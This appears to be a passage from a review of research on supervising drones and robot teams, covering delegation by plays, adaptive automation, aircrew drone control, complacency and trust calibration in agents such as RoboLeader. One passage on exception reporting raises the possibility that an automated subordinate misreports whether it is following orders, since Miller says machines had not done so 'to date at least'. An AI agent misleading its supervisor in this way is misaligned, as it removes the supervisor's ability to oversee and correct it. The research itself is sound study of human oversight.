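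This precision gives the supervisor many possible settings. Even without "none", six levels for each of four tasks allow 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, not counting authority over resources. No one could choose among them in flight, so the scheme depends on good defaults. Miller suggested basing these on standing policy and on what the system can support. For example, if a person can't inspect individual flight-control commands, the software must have "full" or "inform" authority over them.

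### Who changes the division of work

With Playbook, the supervisor decides how much to hand over. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, call this adaptable automation. In adaptive automation, the machine itself changes the division of work. Not everyone keeps to this distinction. Miller's Air Force report, for example, calls Playbook a type of adaptive automation.

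An adaptive system needs a trigger for the change. The trigger may be an event in the mission, a drop in the person's performance, a body signal such as heart rate, or a model's prediction that the person will struggle. A system may also combine several of these.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment that tested automation triggered by a person's performance. Participants identified targets from a drone's images, rerouted a ground robot around obstacles, answered radio messages and watched a map for changes to its icons. In the adaptive condition, software took over target identification if a person had noticed fewer than half of the map changes. In the static condition it took over at a fixed point regardless of performance, and in the manual condition it never did. People with either kind of help then noticed more changes than people without it, and those with adaptive help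 noticed the most. Both kinds of help also lowered reported workload. An earlier study of military air traffic controllers similarly found that an aid that appeared only in heavy traffic reduced workload more than one that was always on.

The simulator evidence for letting software decide when to take over tasks is therefore fairly good. In the field, the software may decide too late, because a measure of performance can take tens of seconds, or many minutes, to register a problem, and the crisis may be over by then. The supervisor may also lose track of which tasks the software has taken over. Adaptable automation avoids that problem, but the supervisor must notice the overload and reassign the work while already overloaded.

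Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo treat this as a trade-off between unpredictability and workload. They suggest starting with a compromise in which the software either asks permission to take over a task or announces that it will unless the person objects. This applies consent and exception to the division of work. They would let some safety responses start without permission.

### Capture the flag with up to eight robots

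*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) provided early experimental evidence for delegation by plays. Participants supervised up to eight robots in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag against an opponent with the same number of robots. Depending on the condition, they could call automated plays, send robots to waypoints by hand, or do both.

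In the first of three experiments, participants could not predict whether the opponent would be offensive or defensive. The delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened the missions. In the second experiment, participants did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although their reported workload rose slightly. This suggests that plays work better with a manual fallback, since a person can correct a play that suits most of the team but not one robot.

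The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which Furukawa describes in more detail in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*. Four of them each restricted people to one way of giving commands: one robot at a time by waypoint, one robot at a time by play, all robots by waypoint, or all robots by "superplay". A play was a behaviour such as patrolling the border, while a superplay set a group of robots to offence, defence or a mixture. The other four interfaces let people choose how many robots each command applied to. The most flexible also let them choose among waypoints, plays and superplays.

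People performed better using the flexible interfaces with four robots, but not with eight. They reported more workload with eight robots than with four, and more when they had only waypoints than when they could call plays. Automated plays seem to have reduced workload, but the number of choices may have added to it.

Furukawa tested this explanation on a simulated supervisor that took longer to decide when an interface offered more options. For interfaces with a choice of group size, Furukawa assumed that a team of four robots would need manual correction 20% of the time with waypoints, 10% with plays and 5% with superplays, and that these rates would double for a team of eight. Across 1,000 runs per condition, workload was high on the most flexible interface, especially with eight robots, and the pattern resembled people's own ratings.

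The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the model assumed from the start that extra options take time, so some disadvantage from flexibility was bound to appear. The model also underestimated the workload of commanding all the robots at once, and fitted better only after Furukawa raised the correction rates for those interfaces. The explanation is plausible, but an experiment that varied only the number of options would test it more directly.

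In a follow-up RoboFlag experiment, 12 participants supervised either more or fewer robots than the opponent had, with a flexible or a restricted interface. The results supported earlier findings that people had trouble timing actions. Previous work had also found that people with small teams struggled more when they could use only automation, perhaps because one badly timed play commits a larger share of a small team.

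### When delegation costs more than it saves

Miller acknowledged that delegating to a poorly trained or mismatched subordinate can create more work than it saves. A rough calculation shows when this happens with plays. Suppose that giving a team detailed orders takes 60 seconds, while choosing and calling a play takes 15. If the play turns out not to fit, the supervisor needs another *r* seconds to sort out the problem. If this happens in a share *p* of calls, the play saves time on average when:

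15 + p × r < 60

If recovering from a failed play takes 60 seconds, calling the play saves time as long as it fails less than 75% of the time. But a failed play may leave the robots in the wrong places, and if recovery then takes 150 seconds, the limit falls to 30%. If a longer menu also raises the time for choosing a play from 15 seconds to 30, the limit falls to 20%. Adding plays to a library can therefore make matters worse unless the new plays fit more situations.

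Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, named similar risks: high or uneven workload and slow switching between tasks. Their proposed interface for Army robots offered templates for reconnaissance, surveillance, and finding and destroying roadside bombs. The supervisor would fill in some details and could leave others to the software. The display also showed the robots' condition, sensor data and messages. All this information risked overloading the supervisor, so the designers added an on-screen assistant to suggest the next step and point out critical problems. They had so far developed only one team behaviour, the bomb search.

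DARPA's later swarm trials used plays with far larger groups, but any library of plays covers only situations that someone foresaw. When no play fits, the supervisor has to go back to giving detailed orders, which was the most demanding method in RoboFlag, and probably has to do so when something has already gone wrong.

Human teams cope better with such gaps. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, gives the example of the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which players run far downfield for a long pass. If the quarterback can't throw, he may run with the ball instead, because the wider aim is to gain ground. The captain also doesn't need to tell the team not to shoot their opponents. Miller calls these shared, unstated rules and priorities a "backplane", and giving machines one has proved very difficult.

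Drones do have small parts of it. Miller and researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory later added play calling to drone control systems that already had default behaviours, such as flying to a set point after losing the control signal and raising an alert when fuel ran low. A supervisor could call a play without repeating these defaults. Miller wanted to connect plays and defaults more closely, so that the system would give a warning before starting a play that would run the fuel too low. But if the drone watching the bridge loses its signal and leaves, a supervisor who has forgotten the default may still think it has malfunctioned.

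Miller also argued that explicit orders make subordinates easier to monitor, because the supervisor knows what to expect and can ask to hear mainly about departures from it. An anaesthesiologist who oversees several subordinates, for example, reviews their plans at the start and gets periodic updates, but lets only significant deviations interrupt other work. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, aircraft waited mainly because the supervisor had not noticed that they needed help, and reports of this kind might reduce that waiting. Such reports depend on the subordinate's honesty, which Miller could assume in 2014. He wrote that machines, "to date at least", never tried to mislead a supervisor about whether they were following orders.

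*How different delegation forms can preserve control in Human Machine Teams* (2023), a thesis from Radboud University, compared delegating by plays, by orders for single tasks and by goals alone. People cooked in a simulated kitchen with an AI teammate whose abilities were impaired to different degrees. The thesis compared performance, trust, people's sense of control and whom they held responsible. Each form had strengths and weaknesses, and the thesis suggests matching the form to the situation, possibly by switching during the work. Deciding when to switch gives the supervisor one more task, but if the software decides instead, the supervisor may not realise how much it is now deciding alone.

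## Aircrews direct drones from the cockpit (2006 to 2016)

A supervisor can call a play only if the drone accepts their commands. Army drones usually belong to a separate unit, which launches them and flies them from a ground station. To use one, a helicopter crew has to get some or all of the control from that unit, often in mid-flight.

### What passes to the aircrew at each level

NATO's standard for drone control systems, STANAG 4586, sorts these arrangements into five levels of interoperability. NATO wrote the levels for ground stations, but *Manned-Unmanned Teaming of Aircraft* (McLaughlin, 2013), a review for Canada's defence research agency, notes that people commonly apply them to crewed aircraft too.

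| Level | What the aircrew can do | What stays with the drone's own unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's pictures or data through someone else | All control |
| 2 | Receive them directly from the drone | All control |
| 3 | Also operate the payload, such as a camera | Flying the drone |
| 4 | Also direct the drone's flight | Launch and recovery |
| 5 | Also launch and recover it | Nothing |

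At level 4, a crew can direct a drone's flight without steering it. In a test that DefenceTalk describes, the crew of an Apache, a two-seat attack helicopter, could change the drone's speed and height and choose whether it flew a circle, a racetrack or a figure of eight. A small helicopter stood in for the drone.

Going up a level moves control of the drone from one group of people to another but, unlike the ten levels of automation, does not specify how much the drone decides alone. A crew at level 4 might set every waypoint or order the drone to watch a bridge. The levels also describe only what the equipment allows. NATO counts weapons as payload along with sensors, so "level 3" does not establish whether the crew may fire them.

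NATO defines handover as passing control of a drone, its payload or its data link from one control station to another. NATO's standard specifies the messages and equipment for this, but not how proficient the new operator must be. A crew that takes over mid-flight may also inherit default behaviour someone else set before the flight, such as what the drone does if it loses its data link.

### Demonstrations with Army helicopters

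The US Army tried level 4 early, in a programme called Airborne Manned/Unmanned System Technology. Ramon Lopez reports that a ground station in Arizona transferred control of a Hunter reconnaissance drone to an Apache, whose crew sent it 10 km ahead to scout the route. McLaughlin describes what was probably the same demonstration, which she dates to 2001, and reports that the crew controlled the drone and its cameras for 76 minutes, directing the flight by waypoints.

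The Hunter Standoff Killer Team built on this work by linking an Apache, a Hunter and a Black Hawk command helicopter with Navy and Air Force fighters. *Hunter standoff killer team (HSKT) ground and flight test results* (Moreland, Ennis and colleagues, 2007) describes decision aids that developers added to both helicopters to improve the crews' situation awareness. Progress was slow, and according to FlightGlobal the programme stalled at one point because the Army's Hunters and most of its Apaches were in Iraq, and engineers had found a software fault in the targeting pod. In 2005 the three services exchanged targeting messages, but those tests took place on ramps and taxiways, according to NAVAIR's *Hunter Standoff Killer Team ACTD Success*.

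The main result, from a live-fire exercise in 2006, was that a crew could direct a drone and attack with its help. An Apache crew took level 4 control of one Hunter and used the drone's laser to guide the Apache's own missiles. McLaughlin's account of the exercise includes no measure of how hard the crew found it.

By then the Army also had the simpler aim of getting drone video into as many cockpits as possible. It began equipping Apaches for level 2 in late 2008 and fitted a similar system to 180 Kiowa Warrior scout helicopters in 2011. Both types flew that September in the Manned Unmanned System Integration Capability exercise (MUSIC) at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, alongside five types of drone. Helicopter crews watched the drones' video and relayed it to soldiers on the ground.

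Accounts differ on whether any crew did more than that. C. Todd Lopez's *Exercise integrates manned, unmanned aircraft* (2011) reports that a newer Apache, the Block III, controlled a Gray Eagle, a large drone that can carry weapons. But Shephard Media's *MUSIC 2011 highlights manned-unmanned teaming* lists only the older Block II Apache and the Kiowa, both at level 2.

Sources also disagree about how one newly trained "universal operator" on the ground flew a Shadow, a Hunter and a Gray Eagle from a single station. Hawkins (2011), in *Battlefield Vision Brings Together Army Aircraft*, says the operator flew all three "simultaneously", while McLaughlin says the operator flew them consecutively. Only in Hawkins's account did one person supervise more than one drone at a time.

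MUSIC also gave one drone several supervisors, reversing the usual ratio. A Gray Eagle carried three cameras, and three people on the ground each used one to track a separate target. Defense Media Network's *MUSIC 2011 Spotlights New Army UAS Capabilities* (2011) quotes an engineer as saying that a soldier could point the camera directly instead of explaining to its operator where to look. Authority over a single drone can therefore be split by function, with one person flying it and others using its sensors.

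None of this measured the people involved. The teams rehearsed for four weeks, contractors played the soldiers, and one manager called it a "scripted exercise". A script makes supervision much easier because everyone knows which drone will need attention next.

In spring 2012 Apache Block III crews faced less scripted conditions when they fought a dedicated opposing force at the National Training Center in California. The Pentagon's test office, quoted by McLaughlin, found that crews could consistently get video from a Gray Eagle (level 2) but had some trouble establishing and keeping control of its sensor (level 3). The testers wanted the cause of the data-link dropouts found. A dropout can also do more harm at level 3, where it may leave the camera pointing the wrong way during an attack, than at level 2, where the crew only loses video.

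Apaches did get level 4 equipment. Shephard Media's *Apache controls Gray Eagle UAV* reports a manufacturer's statement that a crew in flight had controlled a Gray Eagle's sensor and flight path. The company overlooked the Hunter trials when it called this the first time anyone had controlled a drone from an Apache in flight. According to the trade magazine ADT (2023), later equipment gave crews the same control over the Shadow.

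### What ten Apache pilots did with one drone

*AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment* (Durbin and Hicks, 2009) describes the Army's 2007 study of Apache crews, which put ten pilots through ten air escort missions in a simulator after two days of training. The pilot in the back seat flew the helicopter. The copilot-gunner in front ran its sensors and weapons, and could use one drone at levels 2 to 4. A separate operator at a workstation could also fly the drone.

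Afterwards the crews rated about thirty tasks on the Bedford scale, which measures a person's spare capacity from 1 to 10. At 3, the person has enough for any extra task they would want to take on. At 5, they can't give extra tasks the attention those tasks need, and at 10 they give up on the task. The Army required the Block III cockpit to keep ratings at 6 or below, and preferably 5 or below.

| | Gunner | Pilot |
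|---|---|---|
| Crew's rating with the drone | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Crew's estimate for a similar mission without it | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Expert observers' rating with the drone | 4.9 | 4.3 |

The gunners thought the drone slightly reduced their workload. They had an extra sensor to manage, but its steep view from above made targets easier to find, and spotting targets from further away gave them more time. The comparison is weak, though, because the ratings without a drone were estimates.

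The observers' ratings are less reassuring. The observers were two experienced Apache pilots who could see every display and the position of every enemy, so they noticed mistakes that the crews missed. Their average rating for the gunners was 4.9, which only just met the preferred limit. All these figures are averages, so they can meet the limit even if some individual ratings exceed it. The pilots' mean rating for evasive manoeuvres was 5, and one crew member commented that these were too demanding to combine with using the drone.

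Eye tracking showed that gunners working with the drone spent 49% of the time looking at the screen with its video and 14% at the screen for the helicopter's own sensor. In a single mission without the drone, the gunner looked at the helicopter's sensor screen 78% of the time, so the drone seems to have mostly replaced that sensor in the gunner's attention instead of adding to it. Gunners rarely looked out of the window, at 6% of the time with the drone and 2% without. The crew kept watch outside only because the pilots, who did not operate the drone, looked out about 75% of the time, but a fighter pilot directing drones from a single-seat cockpit has no second crew member to do this.

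Busy gunners occasionally stopped answering the radio or let their own sensor drift to the end of its travel. Some asked for level 4 control of the drone and then didn't take it. This did no harm in the simulator, but in a real handover two people could each believe the other was flying the drone.

Several crews made a more serious error by flying close to or directly over their targets and firing missiles outside the permitted limits. Durbin and Hicks blamed the short training and a lack of symbols showing where the helicopter and the drone were in relation to the target. A gunner looking through the drone's camera sees the target from the drone's position, and could plausibly lose track of the helicopter's own position. The observers still rated all ten missions successful, because the crews met most of their objectives and nobody crashed or got shot down.

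### Giving several drones tasks from a helicopter

Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich studied a harder problem, in which a two-person helicopter crew directed three drones while flying a transport mission. In their early simulator work, guiding several drones by waypoints caused severe problems. They therefore let the crew give each drone a task, such as scouting a route, much as in delegation by plays. The software planned the task, and once the crew approved the plan, the drone carried it out alone.

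The researchers also gave the pilot flying some of the commander's duties and gave each of the two a software assistant. In 2011 German Army pilots flew demanding missions with changing scenarios in the simulator. According to McLaughlin, they had expected the drones to add to their workload but found that it fell.

That result is encouraging, but McLaughlin's summary gives no figures for it, and workload also proved difficult to tune in the wider German project. The concept combined task-level orders, a new division of duties and the assistants, so a lower workload would not show which of them was responsible. The project's flight tests were more modest than its simulations. In 2011 the team flew selected functions on miniature drones, with a ground station in place of the helicopter. McLaughlin reports that the German Tiger helicopter would probably stay at level 3 for the time being, because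 higher levels needed drones with more autonomy and raised certification problems.

Two American simulator studies in McLaughlin's review separate some of these effects. Shively and colleagues (2011) had six people act as helicopter copilots whose main task was identifying targets. They directed a drone by plays or by editing waypoints, or had no drone. Plays reduced their workload and improved target identification, without affecting how they answered radio queries. Flaherty and colleagues (2006) gave seven test pilots two drones each over 24 missions. Side-by-side displays worked for two drones, but the researchers thought that more drones might need new kinds of display. A person would still have to look at a third drone's images even if software planned its route.

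The Munich group later built an assistant for moments when the crew has too much to do (Brand and Schulte, 2021). It estimates the crew's current and future tasks and workload, and takes over more or less of the work accordingly. The group tested it in a helicopter simulator.

### Handing drones from one person to another

The Munich work was Germany's contribution to HFM-170, the NATO research group for which Draper and van Breda wrote the introduction. Eight countries presented 15 technology demonstrations at meetings roughly every six months over three years. Several concerned sharing drones among people. Canada had several crew members control one aircraft, and Portugal looked at distributing workload among operators. Many demonstrations used real vehicles in the air, on the ground or on water.

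NATO had told the group to favour demonstrations over discussions of research papers. Each country also kept its own research agenda, and only one demonstration, by the Netherlands and the United States, became a fully joint project. HFM-170 is therefore a good survey of what engineers could build, but a poor basis for comparing how many vehicles a person could handle.

Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, measured this with experienced military operators in a simulated ground control room. They separated two jobs that a single fan-out figure tends to combine, the first of which was monitoring the drones' technical health. Five operators began with five drones each, comparing 13 readings per drone against a paper checklist. One check took five minutes, and finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes. When the software marked abnormal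 readings and showed all the drones at once, a check took two minutes and operators noticed most faults within about five seconds. With one status icon per drone on a map, they managed 15 to 17 drones.

Adding graphs of each reading over time helped operators find the source of a fault in under five minutes in 95% of cases. But they spent more time investigating, so they managed only ten drones. With the display that supported the larger fleet, operators checked each drone less thoroughly. Practice may account for some of the improvement, since the same five people used every version.

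The second job was carrying out missions, and one operator could handle far fewer drones at it. Ten operators tracked a vehicle better with two linked drones than with one, keeping the camera locked on it for 42% of the time instead of 31%. But when they had to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline with three drones, seven of the ten gave up before the end. They had no helicopter to worry about and the drones flew themselves, but the seven gave up because they couldn't make sense of three video feeds.

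Porat and colleagues next compared one operator with a team sharing the same number of drones. With three drones, the team missed 1% of the vehicles entering or leaving the building, while the single operator missed 3%. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the single operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission instead of three and a half. The single operator had software tools that the team lacked, so better tools might have removed some of the team's disadvantage. With four drones, single operators felt lost and sometimes ignored a drone, while teams of four talked constantly.

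The researchers therefore shifted from raising the number of drones per person to helping people pass drones to one another. Their most successful aid, "Castling Rays", showed each operator which drone currently had the best view of their target. A control station can pass on the data link instantly, but the new supervisor still has to work out what the camera is pointed at and why. Castling Rays helps with this part of handover, which NATO's definition leaves out.

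Splitting one vehicle between two people has a similar drawback. In another of Porat and colleagues' studies, one person drove a ground robot along a border fence while a second watched for hazards. The robot often stopped late because the observer had to tell the driver to stop. When one person did both jobs, that delay disappeared, but operators missed 6% of obstacles instead of 3% and took nine seconds instead of three to spot a hazard on the fence.

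## Calibrating trust in a subordinate agent (2009 to 2018)

The operators in Porat and colleagues' control room still judged the drones' video themselves. As software takes over more of the watching and planning, more of the supervisor's job is catching its mistakes, which people often do badly. The classic evidence comes from cockpit research in the early 1990s, which later work on robot teams built on.

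### Missing the failures of steady automation

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation with three tasks. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and balanced fuel between tanks by hand, while software watched four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the software caught one, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the fault on the gauge and press a key.

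For one group, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for half the group and nine (56.25%) for the rest. For the other group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone knew that the software could miss faults and that catching them was their job.

In the first ten minutes the groups did about equally well. In every later ten-minute block, the people with changeable software caught significantly more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with steady software stayed low. After 100 minutes the researchers switched the software off. The people who had used steady software then improved but did not catch up, although both groups had been equally good at finding faults by hand.

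People overlooked the steady software's failures whether it caught 56% of faults or 87.5%, with no significant difference between the two. The cause therefore seems to have been its consistency rather than its detection rate. The researchers' explanation was that people form a view of a device early on and stop revising it if nothing seems to change.

The journal version, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), covers 40 people and adds that they caught the failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whatever the pattern of reliability. Complacency therefore depends on having other tasks to do, as a supervisor of several vehicles always does.

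The participants looked at the gauges less partly because the researchers had told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. That is a fair defence against the charge of complacency when the software misses two faults in ten minutes, but a weaker one when it misses seven.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found complacency in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome it, so more training may not help much. Exercises could include deliberate faults that would be unacceptable in real operations, so that supervisors see failures more often than they would with a good system.

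### An agent between the person and the robots

The US Army Research Laboratory studied this problem using RoboLeader, a software agent that manages a team of ground robots for the supervisor. It gathers information from the robots, works out new routes and sends the robots their waypoints. If a hostile area appears on the map, RoboLeader finds the robots whose routes cross it and plots each one a tight detour that rejoins its old route, to save as much of the planned search as possible. Under this form of management by consent, the supervisor accepts the new route or drags the waypoints elsewhere.

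*RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010) tested the RoboLeader agent with 30 people, who each ran one mission with four robots and one with eight. Half had RoboLeader to help replan routes, and it made no mistakes in this experiment. The other half replanned routes by hand. All participants had to find ten insurgents and ten roadside bombs in the robots' video, and six events per mission forced a change of route. Five questions per mission, such as which robot was closest to a certain place, tested their situation awareness.

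| | 4 robots, by hand | 4 robots, RoboLeader | 8 robots, by hand | 8 robots, RoboLeader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 75% | 77% | 61% | 63% |
| Awareness questions right | 46% | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 67 | 61 | 71 | 67 |

Doubling the number of robots made every measure in the table significantly worse, and RoboLeader made no significant difference to any of them. Its one clear benefit was shorter missions, which took 20.7 minutes instead of 23.8, excluding the time people spent replanning. This suggests that its routes were better. RoboLeader had taken over the route planning, but people were still limited by having to look at every robot's video.

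People with RoboLeader also enlarged the robots' video images significantly less often, which Chen and colleagues called complacency. If so, they had extended their trust in RoboLeader from a task it did perfectly to one it did not do at all. The label may be too harsh, because these people found as many targets as the others, and their missions were 13% shorter, which left less time to enlarge images.

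RoboLeader did better at a task that depended on coordinating the robots. In a later experiment in the series, people had to surround moving targets with the robots. They succeeded 63% of the time when manually controlling the robots and 89% of the time with RoboLeader, and they reported less workload with RoboLeader.

### False alarms and misses

Calibration is hard to study with perfect advice, since the right policy is to accept all of it. Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011), in *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, therefore made RoboLeader fallible. Forty people each supervised four robots while watching gauges and answering spoken questions. For half of them, RoboLeader proposed needless route changes, and for the other half it failed to react to some real events. Each kind of error came in versions labelled 60% and 90% reliable.

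The 60% version that missed events reacted to only two of ten real events, and the 90% version reacted to eight. The percentages are higher apparently because they also count as correct the moments when nothing happened and RoboLeader did nothing, so a supervisor told that it was "60% reliable" could hardly have guessed that it would miss four events in five.

The table averages the results over both reliability levels and over crowded and less crowded scenes.

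| | RoboLeader gave false alarms | RoboLeader missed events |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary route changes made | 97% | 71% |
| Insurgents found | 83% | 59% |
| Awareness questions right | 20% | 35% |

Misses hurt performance more than false alarms did. A person who expects misses has to keep scanning the map for new events, which takes attention away from the video. This scanning probably also explains why people who dealt with misses knew more about where their robots were. The extra manual work does not seem to have caused the drop in performance, because people found about as few insurgents when they had to fix two routes alone as when they had to fix eight.

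The misses also produced something like the complacency seen in the 1990s. When RoboLeader reacted to two events in ten, people made about 66% of the necessary changes. When it reacted to eight, they made 76%. For every ten events, RoboLeader reacted to six more, but people made only about one more of the necessary changes. They seem to have found many events themselves when RoboLeader found few, and hardly any when it found most.

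Researchers divide this behaviour into compliance, which is acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance, which is assuming all is well when it doesn't. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and misses reduce reliance. A single trust rating can't separate them. In this experiment, the two groups gave RoboLeader similar trust scores on a 22-item questionnaire, even though they worked with it quite differently.

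False alarms looked fairly harmless in this experiment partly because they were easy to check. Only a real event put a coloured square on the map. In an earlier Army experiment that spread the tasks over two monitors, checking took more effort, and people who were good at dividing their attention began to disregard a system prone to false alarms. Checking a drone's report of a missile launcher behind a hill could require flying there.

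Performance also varied a good deal from person to person. With the version that missed most events, people who did well on tests of spatial ability made 74% of the route changes, against 56% for the others. People who rated themselves good at focusing and shifting attention made 73%, against 60% for the others, but this gap disappeared with the better version. Frequent video game players did better across the tasks as a whole. The Army could select supervisors on this basis, but an agent that only gifted supervisors can correct is arguably badly designed. The exact gaps are also unreliable, because each version of the experiment had only ten people.

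### Showing the plan, the reasons and the likely outcome

If people check the wrong things, the agent could show them where to look. Chen's group at the Army laboratory developed a model of what an agent should display, called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency. It has three levels, which follow the three parts of situation awareness:

- **Level 1:** what the agent is doing and plans to do
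- **Level 2:** why, including the limits and priorities it took into account
- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is

Suppose RoboLeader proposes sending a robot around a market square. At level 1, the supervisor sees the new route. Level 2 adds that the agent is avoiding a reported ambush and put safety ahead of speed. Level 3 adds that the detour should take four minutes and that the report is an hour old and may be out of date. A supervisor who has just heard that soldiers cleared the square can then see which assumption is wrong.

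Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested the levels on people directing a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles (*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, 2016). For each mission, an agent offered two plans and recommended one. Every participant completed eight missions with level 1 alone, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. In three of each eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the recommendation wrong.

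Someone who always accepted the agent's recommendation would have been right five times in eight. To do better, people had to use the good recommendations (correct use) and turn down the bad ones (correct rejection). They did both more often when the agent showed them more information. They took no longer to respond, and their workload, measured by questionnaire and by other means, did not rise.

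Trust ratings also rose with transparency, but this is harder to interpret. The agent was wrong three times in eight at every level, so its reliability gave people no reason to trust it more. If they already trusted it too much at level 1, the higher ratings meant that their trust became less well calibrated. The rise in correct rejections is a better sign of calibration, because it means that people did not simply accept more of the agent's plans. However, the task made rejection easy by providing a second plan, whereas a pilot who distrusts a drone's only plan has to come up with another.

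### Where the evidence on explanations conflicts

Later experiments support part of this result. In one of them, people who saw more of the basis for automated advice used it more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. Telling some participants each time whether the automation was "somewhat" or "highly" confident had no overall benefit. When the label was "somewhat", people became more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad. They rejected more of both, took longer and reported more workload.

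Studies based on the Army's model also had conflicting results about which level helps. In one experiment, trust rose only when the agent showed its uncertainty, and in another, only when it showed its reasoning. Showing uncertainty made the system seem easier to use in Mercado and colleagues' experiment and harder to use in a similar one. In a test of transparency displays for soldiers, trust rose in only one of the groups, and there were no significant differences in situation awareness or workload.

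Explanations can even make people check less. In an experiment with RoboLeader, access to the agent's reasoning reduced complacency, but adding a piece of ambiguous information increased it again and worsened performance and calibration of trust. Perhaps people who can't interpret a detail take its presence as a sign that the agent has thought of everything. In a follow-up where people had more information about their surroundings, access to the reasoning made little difference, so explanations may matter most to people who have no other way to check.

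Reading explanations also takes time, even though Mercado and colleagues found no delay. A pilot who already spends two thirds of the time making 20-second decisions for four drones would have no time left if each decision came with an explanation that took ten seconds to read.

The remedy may be a better graphical display rather than more text. Furukawa and Parasuraman found that people caught more automation errors with a display that combined several readings into one pattern, even though they looked at it less. Another of their displays, which showed graphically what the automation was set to do, helped people make better decisions.

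This approach may not carry over to every kind of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, concluded that transparency may be a powerful remedy when automation quietly adjusts individual components of a complex system, but warned designers not to assume the same for automation that works like an agent. A display can show the state of a component such as a valve controller, but a short account of an agent's plan has to leave out most of the chain of choices behind it.

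Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulator studies, often with students or other volunteers. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey by a different research group, cautions that laboratory findings on controlling several robots may not hold in complex real settings. The Army has continued the work in aviation, where *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) addresses how transparency and handoffs affect workload, situation awareness and trust.

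On balance, showing an agent's reasoning is worthwhile when the supervisor knows something the agent doesn't and has time to check the reasoning against it, but it is a weak safeguard when the supervisor is already busy.

### Trust in a group

RoboLeader gave the supervisor one agent to judge, whereas a supervisor who deals with eight drones directly has to judge eight and may not judge each one separately. Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids*, had people fly a simulated aircraft while automated aids, some perfectly reliable and some not, helped them watch several gauges. People treated the perfect aids much like the unreliable ones, as if they were all one system. One unreliable subordinate can therefore make a supervisor trust the reliable ones less than they deserve.

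Whether that is a mistake depends on the cause of the failure. If one drone mistakes a fishing boat for a warship because of a dirty lens, the other seven are as good as before. If the cause is recognition software that all eight share, the supervisor should trust all of them less on that task. Because the error looks the same in both cases, the supervisor needs some information about why a drone failed before deciding which drones to trust less. This is a stronger argument for showing an agent's reasoning than the hope that it will build trust.

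A failure can also disappear among successes. Its effect on trust in a single robot gives some idea of how fast. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had 11 people supervise a robot that fetched items from shelves, while they followed a moving ball on another screen. Their average trust, on an 11-point scale, was 7.4 after the robot succeeded and 6.6 after it failed. It was 7.0 when the robot asked for help, so asking cost it little. The researchers then fitted a simple model to the ratings:

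new trust = 0.92 × old trust + *b*

For an item that was hard to reach, *b* was 0.78 after a success, −0.43 after a failure and 0.52 after a request for help. A failure leaves trust about 1.2 points lower than a success would have. Every later attempt shrinks that difference by 8%, so half of it is gone after about eight attempts. If a supervisor had a single level of trust for a team of eight robots, and it changed in the same way, half the effect of a failure would be gone after each robot had made one more attempt, even if the faulty robot was about to fail again.

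*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes a model that treats trust as a single level when one person supervises several vehicles. In the model, trust rises as the automation seems to perform better, and the person then steps in less. The model predicted performance in search-and-rescue tasks to within 2.3%, which gives the single-level assumption some support. But accurate predictions for the whole team are not evidence that the person knows which vehicle is the weak one.

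Finding the weak drone takes more checks than a busy supervisor can make. Suppose nine drones out of ten make an error in 5% of their decisions and the tenth in 25%, and the supervisor has time to check 30 decisions, three per drone. There is a 42% chance (0.75³) that the bad drone makes no error in its three, and a 75% chance (1 − 0.95²⁷) that at least one of the good drones makes an error, so the supervisor could easily suspect the wrong drone. A supervisor who had only the bad drone and spent all 30 checks on it would expect to find seven or eight errors, which would leave little doubt that it was unreliable.

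The supervisor could sensibly give more of the checks to drones that have already made an error, as long as every drone still gets some. Otherwise, a drone that happened to do well at the start stays trusted because nobody checks it again, much like the steady software in the 1992 experiment.

Software keeps records better than people do, so an agent such as RoboLeader could track each robot's errors. The supervisor would then have only one subordinate to judge, but would depend on it to notice and report the failures of all the others. Supervisors handled RoboLeader's misses worse than its other errors.

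## Rules on what an armed subordinate may do alone (2012 to 2026)

At worst, RoboLeader could send a simulated robot down the wrong street, but an armed drone can kill the wrong people, and its supervisor can't undo that. Armed forces therefore decide much of what an armed drone may do on its own before the mission starts, in orders that bind the supervisor as well as the drone.

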